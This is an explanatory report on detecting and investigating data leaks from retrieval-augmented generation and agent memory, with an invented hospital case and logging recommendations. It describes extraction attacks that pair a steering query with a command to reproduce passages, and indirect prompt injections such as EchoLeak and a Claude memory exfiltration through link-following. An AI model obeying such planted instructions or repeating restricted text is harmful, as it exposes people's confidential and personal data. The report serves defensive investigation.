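# Detecting and Reporting Information Leaks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Agent Memory

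## How retrieval and agent memory work, and what counts as a leak

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produces text from patterns it learned in training. It has no built-in knowledge of a company's contracts or of what a user said last week, so developers connect assistants to stores outside the model. Some stores hold documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system answers a question by first searching these documents and giving the passages it finds to the model. Other stores hold agent memory, which is information that an AI agent, an assistant able to act as well as answer, saves and reads back in later sessions. In both cases, the model may repeat the stored text to whoever is asking, so information can reach people or services with no right to it. Anyone investigating such a case needs to know what copies the system made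 and who could access each one.

### From document to answer

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before a user submits a query. Software collects and cleans the documents, then splits each one into chunks, which are passages stored and retrieved as single units. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores each vector with its original text in a searchable index.

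In an organisation, chunks also need access labels. SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform, records who may open each file, but a search index lacks this information until someone copies it across. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how one team of engineers did this. For each document, their pipeline retrieved the access list from SharePoint, worked out any permissions inherited from parent folders, and wrote the resulting list of users and groups into fields on the chunks. Every chunk needs its own label. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure AI Search, its commercial search service, will not filter chunks that lack their document's sensitivity label.

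An access label in the index is a copy, and it goes stale when permissions change at the source. If an administrator revokes someone's access in SharePoint, that person may still get the document's content through the assistant until the next ingestion run. The Microsoft engineers list this as a known limitation, and their customer accepted a bounded delay. In the May 2026 preview of Azure AI Search, the next successful run picks up a permission change on a single item, but a change inherited from a folder, library or site needs an explicit refresh. Until then, the index still applies the old permissions, even if an administrator has restricted the folder correctly at the source. AWS's *Document-level access controls* explains that its service also works out a user's group memberships from data it crawled earlier.

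Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out the remaining steps formally. A user submits a question *q*. The system turns *q* into a vector, and a retriever *R* compares that vector with those of the knowledge base *D* and returns the *k* closest matches:

R(q, D) → D_q

The software joins the question *q* and the passages *D_q* into one prompt, q′ = (q, D_q), and the language model *G* generates the answer, y = G(q′).

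In this basic form, the retriever returns *k* passages for any question, however loosely they fit, so a user can be shown a restricted passage they weren't looking for. The formulas also don't include the identity of the person asking. The model works from whatever text is in the prompt, so any check on who may read that text has to be done by the surrounding software.

Where a system checks permissions matters to an investigator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Metadata filtering compares her identity with the labels on the chunks during the search. The book considers this adequate if someone ensures the integrity of the labels, but brittle where policies change often, because each change affects every chunk. Separate namespaces keep restricted material in a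 partition that her search excludes, but they require duplicating data. Post-retrieval filtering searches everything and removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. It is the easiest of the three to build, but the book calls it insufficient alone because a single failed filter lets a forbidden passage through.

### From conversation to memory

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways content is written to an agent's memory: a user asks the agent to remember something; the agent summarises a conversation unasked; the agent records something it observed, such as a web page; or another agent shares an entry. ChatGPT does the first two. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are details that users explicitly ask it to keep or that it saves by itself as useful context.

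Systems also differ in how they decide what to keep. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) distinguishes between fixed rules ("summarise every *n* turns"), a model that decides when to call memory functions, and a policy trained for the purpose. Fixed rules are predictable. With the other two, the design doesn't show whether a particular remark was stored, so someone has to check the memory.

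The system often stores a condensed version of what happened. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three different days, and the agent makes a lasting entry that the user prefers day before month. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) calls this merging of similar memories consolidation and notes that it can lose details, conditions and the order of events. Lin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which notes in memory sometimes stated a claim with more confidence than the user had.

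The system must then decide where to store each entry and who can read it. *AIM* (2026), a proposal for memory shared by several users and agents, observes that earlier memory systems were built for one agent and one user. Products now support shared memory too. Unify, a vendor of AI assistants, keeps a personal memory for each user and a shared pool for each team. Ambiguous material stays in personal memory by default, and an assistant searches its personal memory and the pool of every team it belongs to. GitHub (2026) describes a memory that several of its coding agents share, so an agent writing code can follow a convention that another noticed while reviewing code.

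Retrieval from memory usually works as it does for documents, by similarity of meaning, sometimes with keywords or a graph of relations. Lin and colleagues state the access rule that a shared memory ought to satisfy:

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

Here π is the principal, meaning the user, team, agent or service whose authority the request uses. For any question *q*, retrieval from the memory *M* may return only entries *m* whose current scope includes π. Unlike the basic RAG formula, this retriever takes π as an argument. But the rule depends on each entry having the right scope, and an entry in a team memory may be scoped to the whole team even if only two people had access to the source document. Lin and colleagues therefore call for a separate release check on each summary, which examines the entries it was derived from.

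Updating a memory reconciles new information with old by replacing an entry, revising it or keeping both versions. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* uses "forgetting" to mean hiding, archiving or giving less weight to an entry as well as removing it, so a memory that someone claims is gone may still be stored. For example, ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but leaves its source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

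Lin and colleagues find across the research literature that one item can leave derivatives in dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, shared stores and audit records. A derivative is a derived copy, summary, memory, cache entry or log line that carries information from an original record. How far the copies spread depends on how the system summarises. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Ameur and colleagues, whose system records the sources of each memory and erases the memory when a source is deleted. Forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Most products don't give users such records of sources. Kumari, in *AI memory explained*, quotes Sriram Subramanya, the head of a software company, who doubts that users can often verify whether a deletion has reached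 every layer.

### What the two stores share

RAG and agent memory often use the same technology. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists vector indices and semantic search among their common components, and cites systems such as HippoRAG that researchers in both areas consider part of their field. The survey distinguishes the two mainly by use, with classical RAG drawing on knowledge that others maintain and agent memory built from the agent's own interactions.

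The more useful difference for tracing a leak is where the text comes from. A chunk is taken from an original with an owner, a file name and a permission history, so an investigator can compare the two. A memory is often the system's paraphrase. It may blend several conversations, no person may ever have read it, and a search for a sentence from the original file will miss it. The provenance of a chunk or memory is the record of its source, writer, time and later changes. For a memory, this record exists only if the system made it at the time.

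### Exposure, leak and exfiltration

An exposure exists when information can reach someone not entitled to it, whether or not it has. A leak occurs when the information does reach such a person. Deliberate exfiltration is a leak that someone causes on purpose, for instance by extracting records through a series of questions or by getting an agent to send them to an outside address.

Research papers use terms for leakage loosely. Bodea and colleagues note that few of the works they reviewed state explicitly which form of leakage they guard against. Their own scheme distinguishes attacks from leakage that occurs during a system's normal operation. They also found that proposed remedies for dataset leakage mostly address personal details reaching end users, and much less often address confidential material reaching unauthorised people inside the organisation.

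*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test that shows how much exposure and leakage can differ. The memory service held entries meant for particular agents within one customer's account. Using a key valid for the whole account, the testers made 164 requests for entries outside the permitted scope. Requests by identifier always returned the entry, and 43.9% of requests through the ordinary similarity search produced a leak. All of those entries were exposed, but only records of real requests could show how many had leaked to real users. Conversely, *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared between users, warns that low leakage in its own tests does not justify running such a memory without access control.

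The recipient may also be software. If the application runs under an account that may read the whole index, and drops a restricted passage before the model or the user receives it, the passage has been exposed, with one weak safeguard, but not leaked. If the application sends the passage to a model that an outside company runs, and the organisation had no right to send it there, the passage has leaked, even if the answer never mentions it. The Microsoft engineers reject filtering after retrieval because by then the data has "already leaked to the application layer", which seems too strong as a general rule.

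To decide whether a given event was a leak, ask: was this recipient entitled to this information for this purpose?

Suppose the insurance officer asks about claim 4471 and the answer includes a paragraph from claim 4472, which a colleague at the same insurer handles. This is a leak even though she did nothing wrong and may have stopped reading at once. Her good faith affects only how serious the leak is.

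A doctor who may open any record on her ward might ask the assistant about a patient because he is her neighbour and she is curious. Her request passes every permission check, but the answer is a leak because her purpose is improper. The same search would be proper if she were treating him. Access filters can't detect this kind of leak, which is one reason Lin and colleagues treat permission to retrieve and appropriate disclosure as separate checks.

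In the last case, which involves memory, an employee tells an assistant about a chronic illness and months later asks it to draft a message to a manager about a deadline. The draft mentions the illness. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models leave out remembered facts where they don't belong, found that medical and health details were the most likely to surface in professional settings, and it counts this as leakage. Under the stricter test used here, nothing has leaked while only the employee has seen the draft, because people are entitled to their own information. The leak occurs if the employee sends the message without reading it and the manager receives health information unrelated to the deadline.

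Whether a leak is also a breach in law is a further question, with legal definitions of its own.

### An invented case: the hospital group

In this invented example, a European hospital group runs an assistant for its staff. The assistant searches 50,000 documents, answers 40,000 questions a day, and keeps a memory for each user and a shared memory for each team. The group keeps full-text logs for 30 days and metadata for 180 days.

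| Date (2026) | Event in the invented case |
|---|---|
| 2 March | A fault in permission syncing makes a personnel folder retrievable by all staff. |
| 16 March | The assistant saves a summary of one file from the folder in a team memory. |
| 20 April | A routine sync repairs the folder's permissions. Nobody notices. |
| 29 May | An employee reports the remembered summary, and the group deletes it. |

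The exposure begins on 2 March, before anyone has asked a question that touches the folder. The repair on 20 April blocks access to the files but not to the summary, which by then is a separate entry that the team can read. Between those dates staff ask the assistant nearly two million questions (49 days at 40,000 a day), and the permission fault alone is not enough to tell whether any of the answers drew on the folder. The employee who comes forward on 29 May has read a paraphrase of part of a personnel file. Unless that employee's work entitled them to read it, at least one leak has occurred.

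## What leaks look like in retrieval and in agent memory

Information can leak from a document store or an agent's memory by several routes, some of which need no attacker. The routes leave different traces, meaning records or lasting changes from which someone can later infer a leak, such as a log of the chunks the retriever returned or a web request to an unfamiliar address. An investigator who knows which traces each route leaves can decide which records to pull first and which clean-looking records are only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

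### Stale or missing permissions

When a chunk's access label is stale or missing, an ordinary question can cause a leak, and the answer may even cite its source correctly.

The trace is a mismatch between the retrieval log and the source file's permission history. Suppose that in the invented hospital case, the log shows that a nurse's question on 9 March returned a chunk from the personnel folder. The investigator needs to check whether the file's permissions gave her access on that date. Current permissions aren't enough, because they may have changed since March. The retriever followed the labels in the index, so a check against those labels would pass every retrieval, including the wrong ones.

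A missing label is easier to find because the chunk's access field stays empty until someone fills it. In either case, the investigator won't find a suspicious query.

### Questions that copy out the store

Someone with ordinary access to an assistant can copy much of its store by asking many questions and saving the answers. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the data-mining conference KDD, provides a common test for such attacks. The paper treats each attacking question as two pieces of text joined together. The "information" steers the retriever towards some part of the store, and the "command" tells the model to reproduce the passages it receives. The attacker changes the information from one question to the next but keeps the command, so the query log may show a run of questions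 from one account that repeat the same wording on different subjects.

The benchmark uses four collections: medical questions and answers, Enron emails, text from Harry Potter, and encyclopaedia entries about Pokémon. Qi and colleagues store them as whole items, chunks or a graph of relations, and combine them with three embedding models and several language models, including GPT-4o. They report that the storage format affects how much an attacker can extract.

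They also test four defences whose assumptions are useful to an investigator. One discards passages whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold, because questions designed to cover new ground often match the retrieved text poorly. In a log, these questions would show up as a series of low similarity scores. Another defence uses a language model to reject questions that ask for documents word for word. Of the remaining two, one instructs the model not to reveal raw private text, and the other instructs it to summarise instead of copying. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around such measures by asking questions similar to a real user's, so normal scores don't rule out extraction.

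*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such attacks obtain by running six published attacks, with 200 questions each, across fourteen language models and four datasets. It scored each attack on coverage, trigger rate and total leakage. Coverage is the number of different chunks the system retrieved, as a share of the most that 200 questions could retrieve. The trigger rate is the share of questions whose answer reproduced more than half of a retrieved chunk, judged by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Total leakage is the number of different chunks that leaked into the answers, as a share of the same maximum as coverage.

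Zhang and colleagues find that the choice of questions and the strength of the command contribute independently, so that total leakage is close to the product of their effects:

leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate

Their averages for the Enron emails allow a rough check. The table uses the attack names from the original papers, and its fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Attack and model | Coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Measured leakage |
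|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoR on Gemini-3-flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| TGTB on Gemini-3-flash | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| IKEA on Gemini-3-flash | 48.2% | 48.0% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| RAG-Thief on GPT-5.1 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The product matches the measured leakage well here, but not everywhere. For RAG-Thief on GPT-5.1 with a set of scientific texts, the product is 4.4% and the measured leakage is 9.9%. RAG-Thief builds new questions from earlier answers, which may be why its two parts aren't independent.

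High coverage shows up as one account receiving unusually many different chunks, and a high trigger rate shows up as answers to that account that repeat the chunks nearly word for word. An investigator who looks only at copied answers can badly overestimate the loss. When the DGEA attack was tested on Gemini-3-flash with the scientific texts, every question triggered copying, but coverage was 6.7% because the questions kept retrieving the same passages.

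The amount leaked depends as much on the model as on the attack. PoR extracted 88.3% of the possible Enron chunks from a system running Gemini-3-flash but 6.8% from one running DeepSeek-V3, where RAG-Thief extracted 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues find that models better at following instructions tend to leak more. The model version in use on the day is therefore part of the evidence, and a test that an organisation passed before it changed models is little evidence of how its system behaved afterwards.

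These percentages are shares of the most chunks an attack's questions could retrieve, not of the whole store. If the invented hospital assistant retrieves five chunks per question, 200 questions can retrieve at most 1,000 chunks, and an attack as successful as PoR on the Enron emails would obtain 883. The hospital group has 50,000 documents, so this is under 2% of its chunks even if each document is a single chunk. But 200 questions are only 0.5% of the assistant's daily traffic, so a count of total queries would not reveal them.

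Attackers can also do without the command. *Silent Leaks* (2025) introduces IKEA, an attack that asks natural-looking questions about concepts likely to appear in the documents and uses the answers to choose further concepts. The paper reports that IKEA outperformed earlier attacks by over 80% in extraction efficiency and over 90% in success rate when the target had various defences. In the LeakDojo comparison, IKEA obtained 7 to 30% of the possible chunks from Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.1, while PoR, the best attack that uses a command, obtained 44 to 88%. The results are compatible because IKEA's main advantage is avoiding modules that block attacks, and none of the three system designs in that comparison included one.

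The remaining trace of questions like these is how much of the store they cover. An account may retrieve from far more of the store than its owner's work would explain, but a new employee reading up on the organisation could look much the same. Detectors and whoever knows the person's job have to tell the two apart.

Neither benchmark covers stale permissions. Both assume that someone is trying to obtain text, so their figures don't measure how often a wrong label leads to a leak.

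### Instructions hidden in a retrieved document

The person who asks the question may also be the victim. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document, email or web page. When a model later receives the text, it follows the instructions as if they came from its user. If the system can also send data out, the instructions can make it transmit anything else in the prompt.

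The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it retrieved the email along with internal material and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker as part of the request. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and at most saw what looked like a broken image.

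Such an attack would leave traces in several places. The email stays in the mailbox unless someone deletes it. A retrieval log would show a message from an outside sender among the passages retrieved for an unrelated question. The stored answer would include the image address containing the leaked data. The answer's list of sources is less reliable, because the attackers also used the email to instruct Copilot not to mention it. The network log might mislead too, because the browser sent the request to a permitted Microsoft service, which then fetched the attackers' address.

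| Date (2025) | Event in the EchoLeak case |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, builds a working demonstration and reports it privately to Microsoft. |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the identifier CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. |
| April | Microsoft carries out initial repairs. |
| May | Microsoft deploys a fix on its own servers. Customers need do nothing. |
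| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Labs publish the flaw. |

The April reservation date comes from GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, and the other dates come from Reddy and Gujral. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused actual data theft in a production system, but they describe only the researchers' demonstrations. EchoLeak was a severe exposure, but no public evidence shows that it led to a leak.

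Researchers have since reported similar flaws in other products. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, by the software developer Simon Willison, collects many of them. In several, the data left through a domain that the vendor had approved. Superhuman, an email assistant, could send the contents of dozens of emails to a Google form because its rules allowed images from a Google domain. Salesforce's list of approved domains still contained one whose registration had lapsed, so researchers registered it and received the data. An investigator who filtered outgoing traffic for unknown domains would have missed the requests in both cases.

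### Answers that contain too much

The model may use retrieved passages that the question didn't need, as when the insurance officer asked about one claim and was told about another. To find this extra text, an investigator matches the sentences of the answer to the retrieved passages and checks whether the question needed each matched passage. This requires the full text of the answer, which many organisations keep for less time than the metadata.

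The summarising defence in Qi and colleagues' benchmark prompts the model for a summary that is sufficient to answer the question and otherwise as short as possible, which is a workable standard for judging answers. Anything beyond that is worth checking, but it isn't necessarily a leak. If the officer may read both claims for her work, the answer is longer than necessary but leaks nothing to her.

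Zhang and colleagues find that changes which make answers more faithful to the retrieved text can also increase leakage under attack. Their experiments don't measure how often surplus text appears without an attack, but the mechanism could plausibly be the same, because a model that sticks closely to its passages will repeat the irrelevant ones too. If surplus text starts appearing in answers on a particular date, it is worth checking whether the retriever or the model changed that day.

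### One person's memory in another person's answer

The most direct leak in agent memory occurs when an assistant reads one principal's entry while answering another. The recipient may be the first to notice, when the assistant refers to a diagnosis or a client they have never mentioned. They may assume the model made it up, since models often do, so the first step is to search the memory store for an entry with that content.

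If the entry exists, the retriever may be at fault, as in the shared-memory test with the account-wide key. The trace is then a memory read by a reader outside the entry's scope.

A scope that is too wide is harder to spot, because the reader is within the entry's scope. An investigator can find the problem only by tracing the entry back to a confidential source. If the system did not record where the entry came from, the investigator has to look for conversations or files with similar content from around the time the entry was written, and may find more than one possible source.

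### Extraction of stored queries

Some agents store earlier users' requests and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. A past request and its solution help the agent by serving as a worked example, but they also put one user's words in another user's prompt. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published MEXTRA, an attack in which a user's questions induce the agent to reveal the requests it has just looked up. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first systematic demonstration of its kind.

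Huang and colleagues ran attacks in the style of MEXTRA against two agents, each with 200 stored records, and obtained more than a quarter of each agent's records with 30 questions. One agent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records and looks up four stored records for each question, so the attack could retrieve at most 120 records, counting repeats. The agent looked up 55 different records and revealed all of them. The other agent, which carries out tasks on the web and looks up three records at a time, revealed 57.

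The counts were the same for all five language models that Huang and colleagues tested. Retrieval in these experiments selected records by comparing the spelling of the new question with that of the stored ones, and the models output every record it selected. The retrieval step, rather than any refusal by the models, limited what the attacker could extract.

The traces resemble those of document extraction on a smaller scale. The user asks more about earlier requests than about any task of their own, and the log of memory reads shows one user retrieving entries written by many others. Since these stores hold requests as users typed them, a text search works well. However, the web agent revealed records through its actions, so an investigator who searches only its written replies could miss them.

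### Memory carried out through an agent's tools

*The Memory Heist* (Ayush Paul, July 2026) showed that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could be made to send out what it remembered about a user. Claude's memory had two parts: a few paragraphs summarizing recent conversations, updated daily and added to every new conversation, and a tool for searching the full history. Paul, a security researcher, considers the memory system itself secure. The weakness arose because Claude could also browse the web.

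Anthropic had anticipated the danger. Willison (2026) explains in the weblog entry *15th July 2026* that Claude was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or that a web search had returned, so that it could not write private data into an address of its own. But it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a website that got Claude to follow a series of links, and the order of its requests to his server revealed his name, home town and employer.

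Willison reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid Paul no reward. The company then stopped Claude from following links within the pages it fetches. Baba Aissa (2026) also reports that Anthropic has corrected the flaw, in *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille*, an article for the French outlet Numerama. Paul demonstrated the attack with his own details and server, so this too was an exposure rather than a leak.

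Most of the records would look normal to an investigator. The summary goes into every conversation, so a log of memory reads has nothing unusual in it. The conversation on Paul's screen looked harmless, and no single web request contained a secret. The evidence is in the sequence of tool calls, which includes many requests in a row to one site that have little to do with what the user asked. An investigator can recover the leaked information only by reading those requests in order.

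### Leakage with no attacker

An assistant can also collect more about a person than they meant to reveal, simply by being helpful. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, October 2026) simulated this with 300 invented users based on US census records. Each user had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and disability, and held 80 conversations with a support assistant. The assistant could consult its memory during conversations in one condition but not in the other, and the system kept the same kind of summaries in both. Afterwards the model tried to infer the attributes from all the summaries.

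The four models tested inferred 56 to 65% of the attribute values correctly with memory and 50 to 57% without it. These percentages give less weight to attributes that largely duplicate one another. The gap was between five and eight points for each model and generally grew with the number of conversations. Memory also improved answer quality, which is why providers offer it.

Kaneko and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. For example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later conversation the assistant assumes the user works shifts, the user confirms it and adds a detail, and the system saves both. Assistants with memory brought up a value known only from an earlier conversation in 38.1% of their responses. In the first conversation, when the memory was still empty, users in both conditions stated an attribute outright in about 14% of their messages. In messages after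 the opening one of a conversation, the share was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

One experiment tested whether the loop reinforces itself by removing the assistant's mentions of certain attributes from its responses. Later disclosures of those attributes fell about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict. An instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes also worked, reducing correct inferences on Qwen3.8-27B from 56% to 51%, about the level without memory.

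The users in the main experiment were language models, and people may behave differently. In a pilot, the researchers asked eight people not to state any of eight attributes over 30 conversations. The model still correctly inferred three to six of the attributes for each person, and for every participant it first inferred more of them while memory was on than while it was off. For seven participants, the model inferred at least one attribute they couldn't remember stating. The sample is large enough to suggest the direction of the effect but too small to estimate its size.

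The loop makes it harder to tell where an entry came from. The system had instructions to record only what users said, but its summaries also included values that the assistant had introduced and the user had not disputed. An entry that lists a disability therefore doesn't prove that the user disclosed one or has one. The investigator has to check the transcript to see who mentioned it first. A refusal to answer can also influence what the model infers. After simulated users declined to discuss health insurance, the model's next guess leaned towards them being uninsured.

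Kaneko and colleagues use "leakage" to mean what the record would reveal to someone who obtained it. No unauthorised person obtained it in their experiments, so in this report's terms they measured how an exposure grows. The exposure becomes a leak if the summaries reach an unauthorised reader by one of the other routes.

### Comparing the traces

| | Document retrieval | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
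| Source record | A file, usually with an owner and a permission history | A conversation, file or observation, which the system may not have linked to the entry |
| Gap between writing and leaking | The document may be years old, but the leak happens when a question retrieves it | The system writes in one session and reads in another, often weeks later |
| Wording | Often verbatim or close to it | Often a paraphrase, but verbatim where the agent stores users' requests |
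| Query pattern | Many questions from one account in extraction; nothing unusual with stale permissions | Possibly a single ordinary question, or none about the subject if memory enters every conversation |
| Whose data | The organisation's, or that of people named in its files | Usually a user's, or that of someone the user discussed |
| What remains after repair of the source | Index copies until the next sync, and text in old answers and logs | Also summaries and other entries, until someone deletes each of them |

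Many searches look for exact text, so they can miss a leak that is worded differently from its source. Huang and colleagues had people read 200 outputs from their experiments with memory, documents and tools. In 12 of the 100 outputs that contained sensitive information, an exact match found nothing because the system had rephrased the information. The sample came from deliberate attacks, so the proportion may be quite different in ordinary use.

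Both columns apply to the invented hospital case. Anyone whose answer drew on the personnel folder probably asked an ordinary question. For that part of the case, the investigator can compare retrieval records with the list of people who should have had access to the folder.

The 16 March summary requires a different search because it is a paraphrase. The employee who reported it read it 74 days after the assistant wrote it and 39 days after the sync repaired the folder. The person whose data it contains may never have used the assistant.

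The summary also shows that the assistant had retrieved the file by 16 March, either in someone's session or in an automatic task run on someone's authority. If that person worked in personnel and was entitled to the file, the fault lies in saving the summary for the whole team. If not, the file may have leaked from the folder on or before 16 March, more than two months before anyone complained.

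### Whether the output channel matters more than the store

Huang and colleagues argue that privacy risk depends on whether information a system uses internally can become visible from outside. They think this is largely determined by the output channel, which may be a written answer, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's result repeated to the user, so a comparison by type of store emphasizes the wrong thing. They describe every system as the same series of steps, from a sensitive source through selection, prompt assembly and execution to what an outsider can observe. They treat extraction from memory as one special case of this series.

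For each attempt *j*, *U_j* is the set of sensitive items that the system selected, and *V_j* is the set that the attacker could recover. An attempt leaks something if *V_j* is not empty, and leaks everything selected if *U_j* ⊆ *V_j*. The ranges below cover five language models, with 30 attacking questions per run.

| Setting | Items in store | Items selected per question | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything selected |
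|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, health-record agent | 200 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Memory, web agent | 200 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Document retrieval | 5 | 2 | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool-call arguments | 5 | 2 | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool result repeated to user | 5 | 2 | 37–100% | 36–100% |

In the table, memory leaked completely and documents only in part, but these results don't establish whether the type of store matters. The memory experiments used 200 records and the document experiment five, the agents and tasks differed, and no experiment changed only the store while keeping the output channel fixed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their document and tool systems are simplified test set-ups and don't represent the full complexity of products in use.

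The two tool settings are a better test of the channel because they differ only in where the data appears. Three of the five models leaked more often when repeating the tool's result than when passing data in the arguments. With MiniMax-M2.5, for example, the share of attempts that leaked something rose from 28% with arguments to 37% with repeated results. GPT-4o leaked something nearly every time in both settings, but its share of complete leaks rose from 49% to 100%. The channel made almost no difference for DeepSeek. The channel therefore has an effect, but the choice of model had a larger one, since the leak rate in the arguments setting alone ranged from 27% to 100% across models.

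The wording of the question had an even larger effect. When the researchers removed the explicit requests for data from the tool experiments and left the task otherwise the same, no model leaked anything in more than 6.7% of attempts. Huang and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on the combination of channel, wording and model, and that no single attack is strongest everywhere. Their results support this conclusion, which is more modest than their title suggests.

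Both product flaws fit this argument. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address, and the attack on Claude sent it out through a series of page visits. Nobody broke into the store in either case, so an investigator who checked only its access records would have found authorised reads. An investigator has to trace the outgoing channel to learn how information left and who received it.

Knowing the channel is less useful for finding what remains after a repair. In the invented case, the personnel file and its summary could both reach staff through the same channel, the assistant's written answers, but the summary remained after the repair because it was in a different store.

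## What to log so that a leak can be reconstructed

An investigator can trace an outgoing channel, or find a summary that remained after its source was removed, only if the system recorded enough at the time. The log needs fields that show which information left the store, who received it, whose authority the request used, what words the recipient saw, and where the information went next.

| Question | Fields for retrieval | Fields for memory |
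|---|---|---|
| Which information? | Document, chunk and version; index version | Memory and version; links to its sources |
| Who received it? | User or service, session, time | The same for every read |
| On whose authority? | Principal; access label and decision | Principal behind each write and read; the entry's scope at that moment |
| In what words? | Query and answer | Text of each version; answers that used it |
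| Where did it go next? | Tool calls and their destinations; memories written | Other memories, agents and summaries that drew on it |

The log needs to record who asked each question. Many assistants query the index through a single service account, so a log that names only this account shows the same "user" every time. The log also needs the access label as it stood at the time of the query. In the invented hospital case, every access decision in March would be logged as "allowed", and only the label "all staff" would point to the fault.

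*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) matches fourteen threats to the records that would reveal them. To catch authorisation failures, it recommends a log that links user, query and document, so that someone can check each retrieval against the document's access list. For documents with hidden instructions, it adds the rank, origin and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each retrieved passage. For tampered memories, it recommends recording the author and hash of every write, and attaching to each answer the identifiers of the memories behind it.

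They also cover caches. If a system stores answers under the wording of the question alone, two customers who both ask about "my recent project status" may get the same answer. Serving a cached answer may involve no new retrieval, so the log has to record whose request created it and who received it later. The work is a position paper and doesn't test whether these records help investigators.

### Following the summary back

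A well-designed log for the invented hospital case might hold these records on 29 May, when the employee complains. The first describes the retrieval on 16 March.

| Field | Retrieval record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event | R-20417, 16 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Recipient | U-2291, a ward manager, in session S-881 |
| Authority | U-2291's permissions, through the assistant's service account |
| Query | Keyed hash only; the text expired on 15 April |
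| Index version | IX-316 |
| Chunks returned | File P-1147, version 6, chunks 3 and 4, each with rank, similarity score and keyed hash |
| Access label | "All staff", from the sync of 2 March |
| Access decision | Allowed |
| Model | Name and version |
| Answer | A-20417, keyed hash only; the text expired on 15 April |
| Tool calls | Create memory M-553 |
| Destinations | U-2291's browser; the hospital group's own model server |

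The second describes the summary that the assistant saved.

| Field | Memory record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Created | 16 March 2026, 10:42, by the assistant, unasked, in session S-881 |
| Authority | U-2291 |
| Model | Name and version |
| Scope | Ward 7 team |
| Sources | Retrieval R-20417; file P-1147, version 6, chunks 3 and 4 |
| Updates | None |
| Reads | 14 April, U-1764; 11 May, U-2950; 29 May, U-3078; each with its answer's identifier |
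| Deleted | 29 May, by an administrator; the text is gone, and the other fields remain |

The employee who complained is U-3078. The investigator starts with the answer that employee saw, finds the memory read behind it, and traces that to M-553. The sources of M-553 lead to R-20417 and to two chunks of a personnel file. On 16 March, only the personnel department had permission to read the file, but the chunks were labelled "all staff". The investigator knows from this that the permission fault let the file's contents into the summary, and that the assistant retrieved the file for a ward manager who had no right to see it.

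The investigator can also use these records to find other answers for which the assistant read the summary. Two of U-3078's colleagues had already received such answers. The text of the 11 May answer is still in the log, so the investigator can read what U-2950 saw. The text of the 14 April answer expired on 14 May. For that answer and the ward manager's, the records prove that the material reached the model but not that the answer repeated it.

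The investigator should then search for every retrieval from the personnel folder between 2 March and 20 April, and for every memory that lists one of those retrievals as a source. This could reveal summaries that nobody has complained about. Without the source links, the investigator would have to search the conversations from around 16 March, whose text has expired.

If the assistant later merges a memory with others, the new version needs to list the sources of all of them so that investigators can trace a leak back past the merge.

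### What Microsoft and AWS ask for

Microsoft's guidance on agent memory recommends that organisations log every create, read, update and delete with identity, time, source and provenance. They should also track where memories spread and measure the share of memory operations that they log with full provenance. But the guidance doesn't define how precise a source must be. A memory that named only session S-881 might satisfy it, but the hospital's investigator couldn't read that conversation because its text no longer exists. Adding one field with a link to the chunk avoids this problem.

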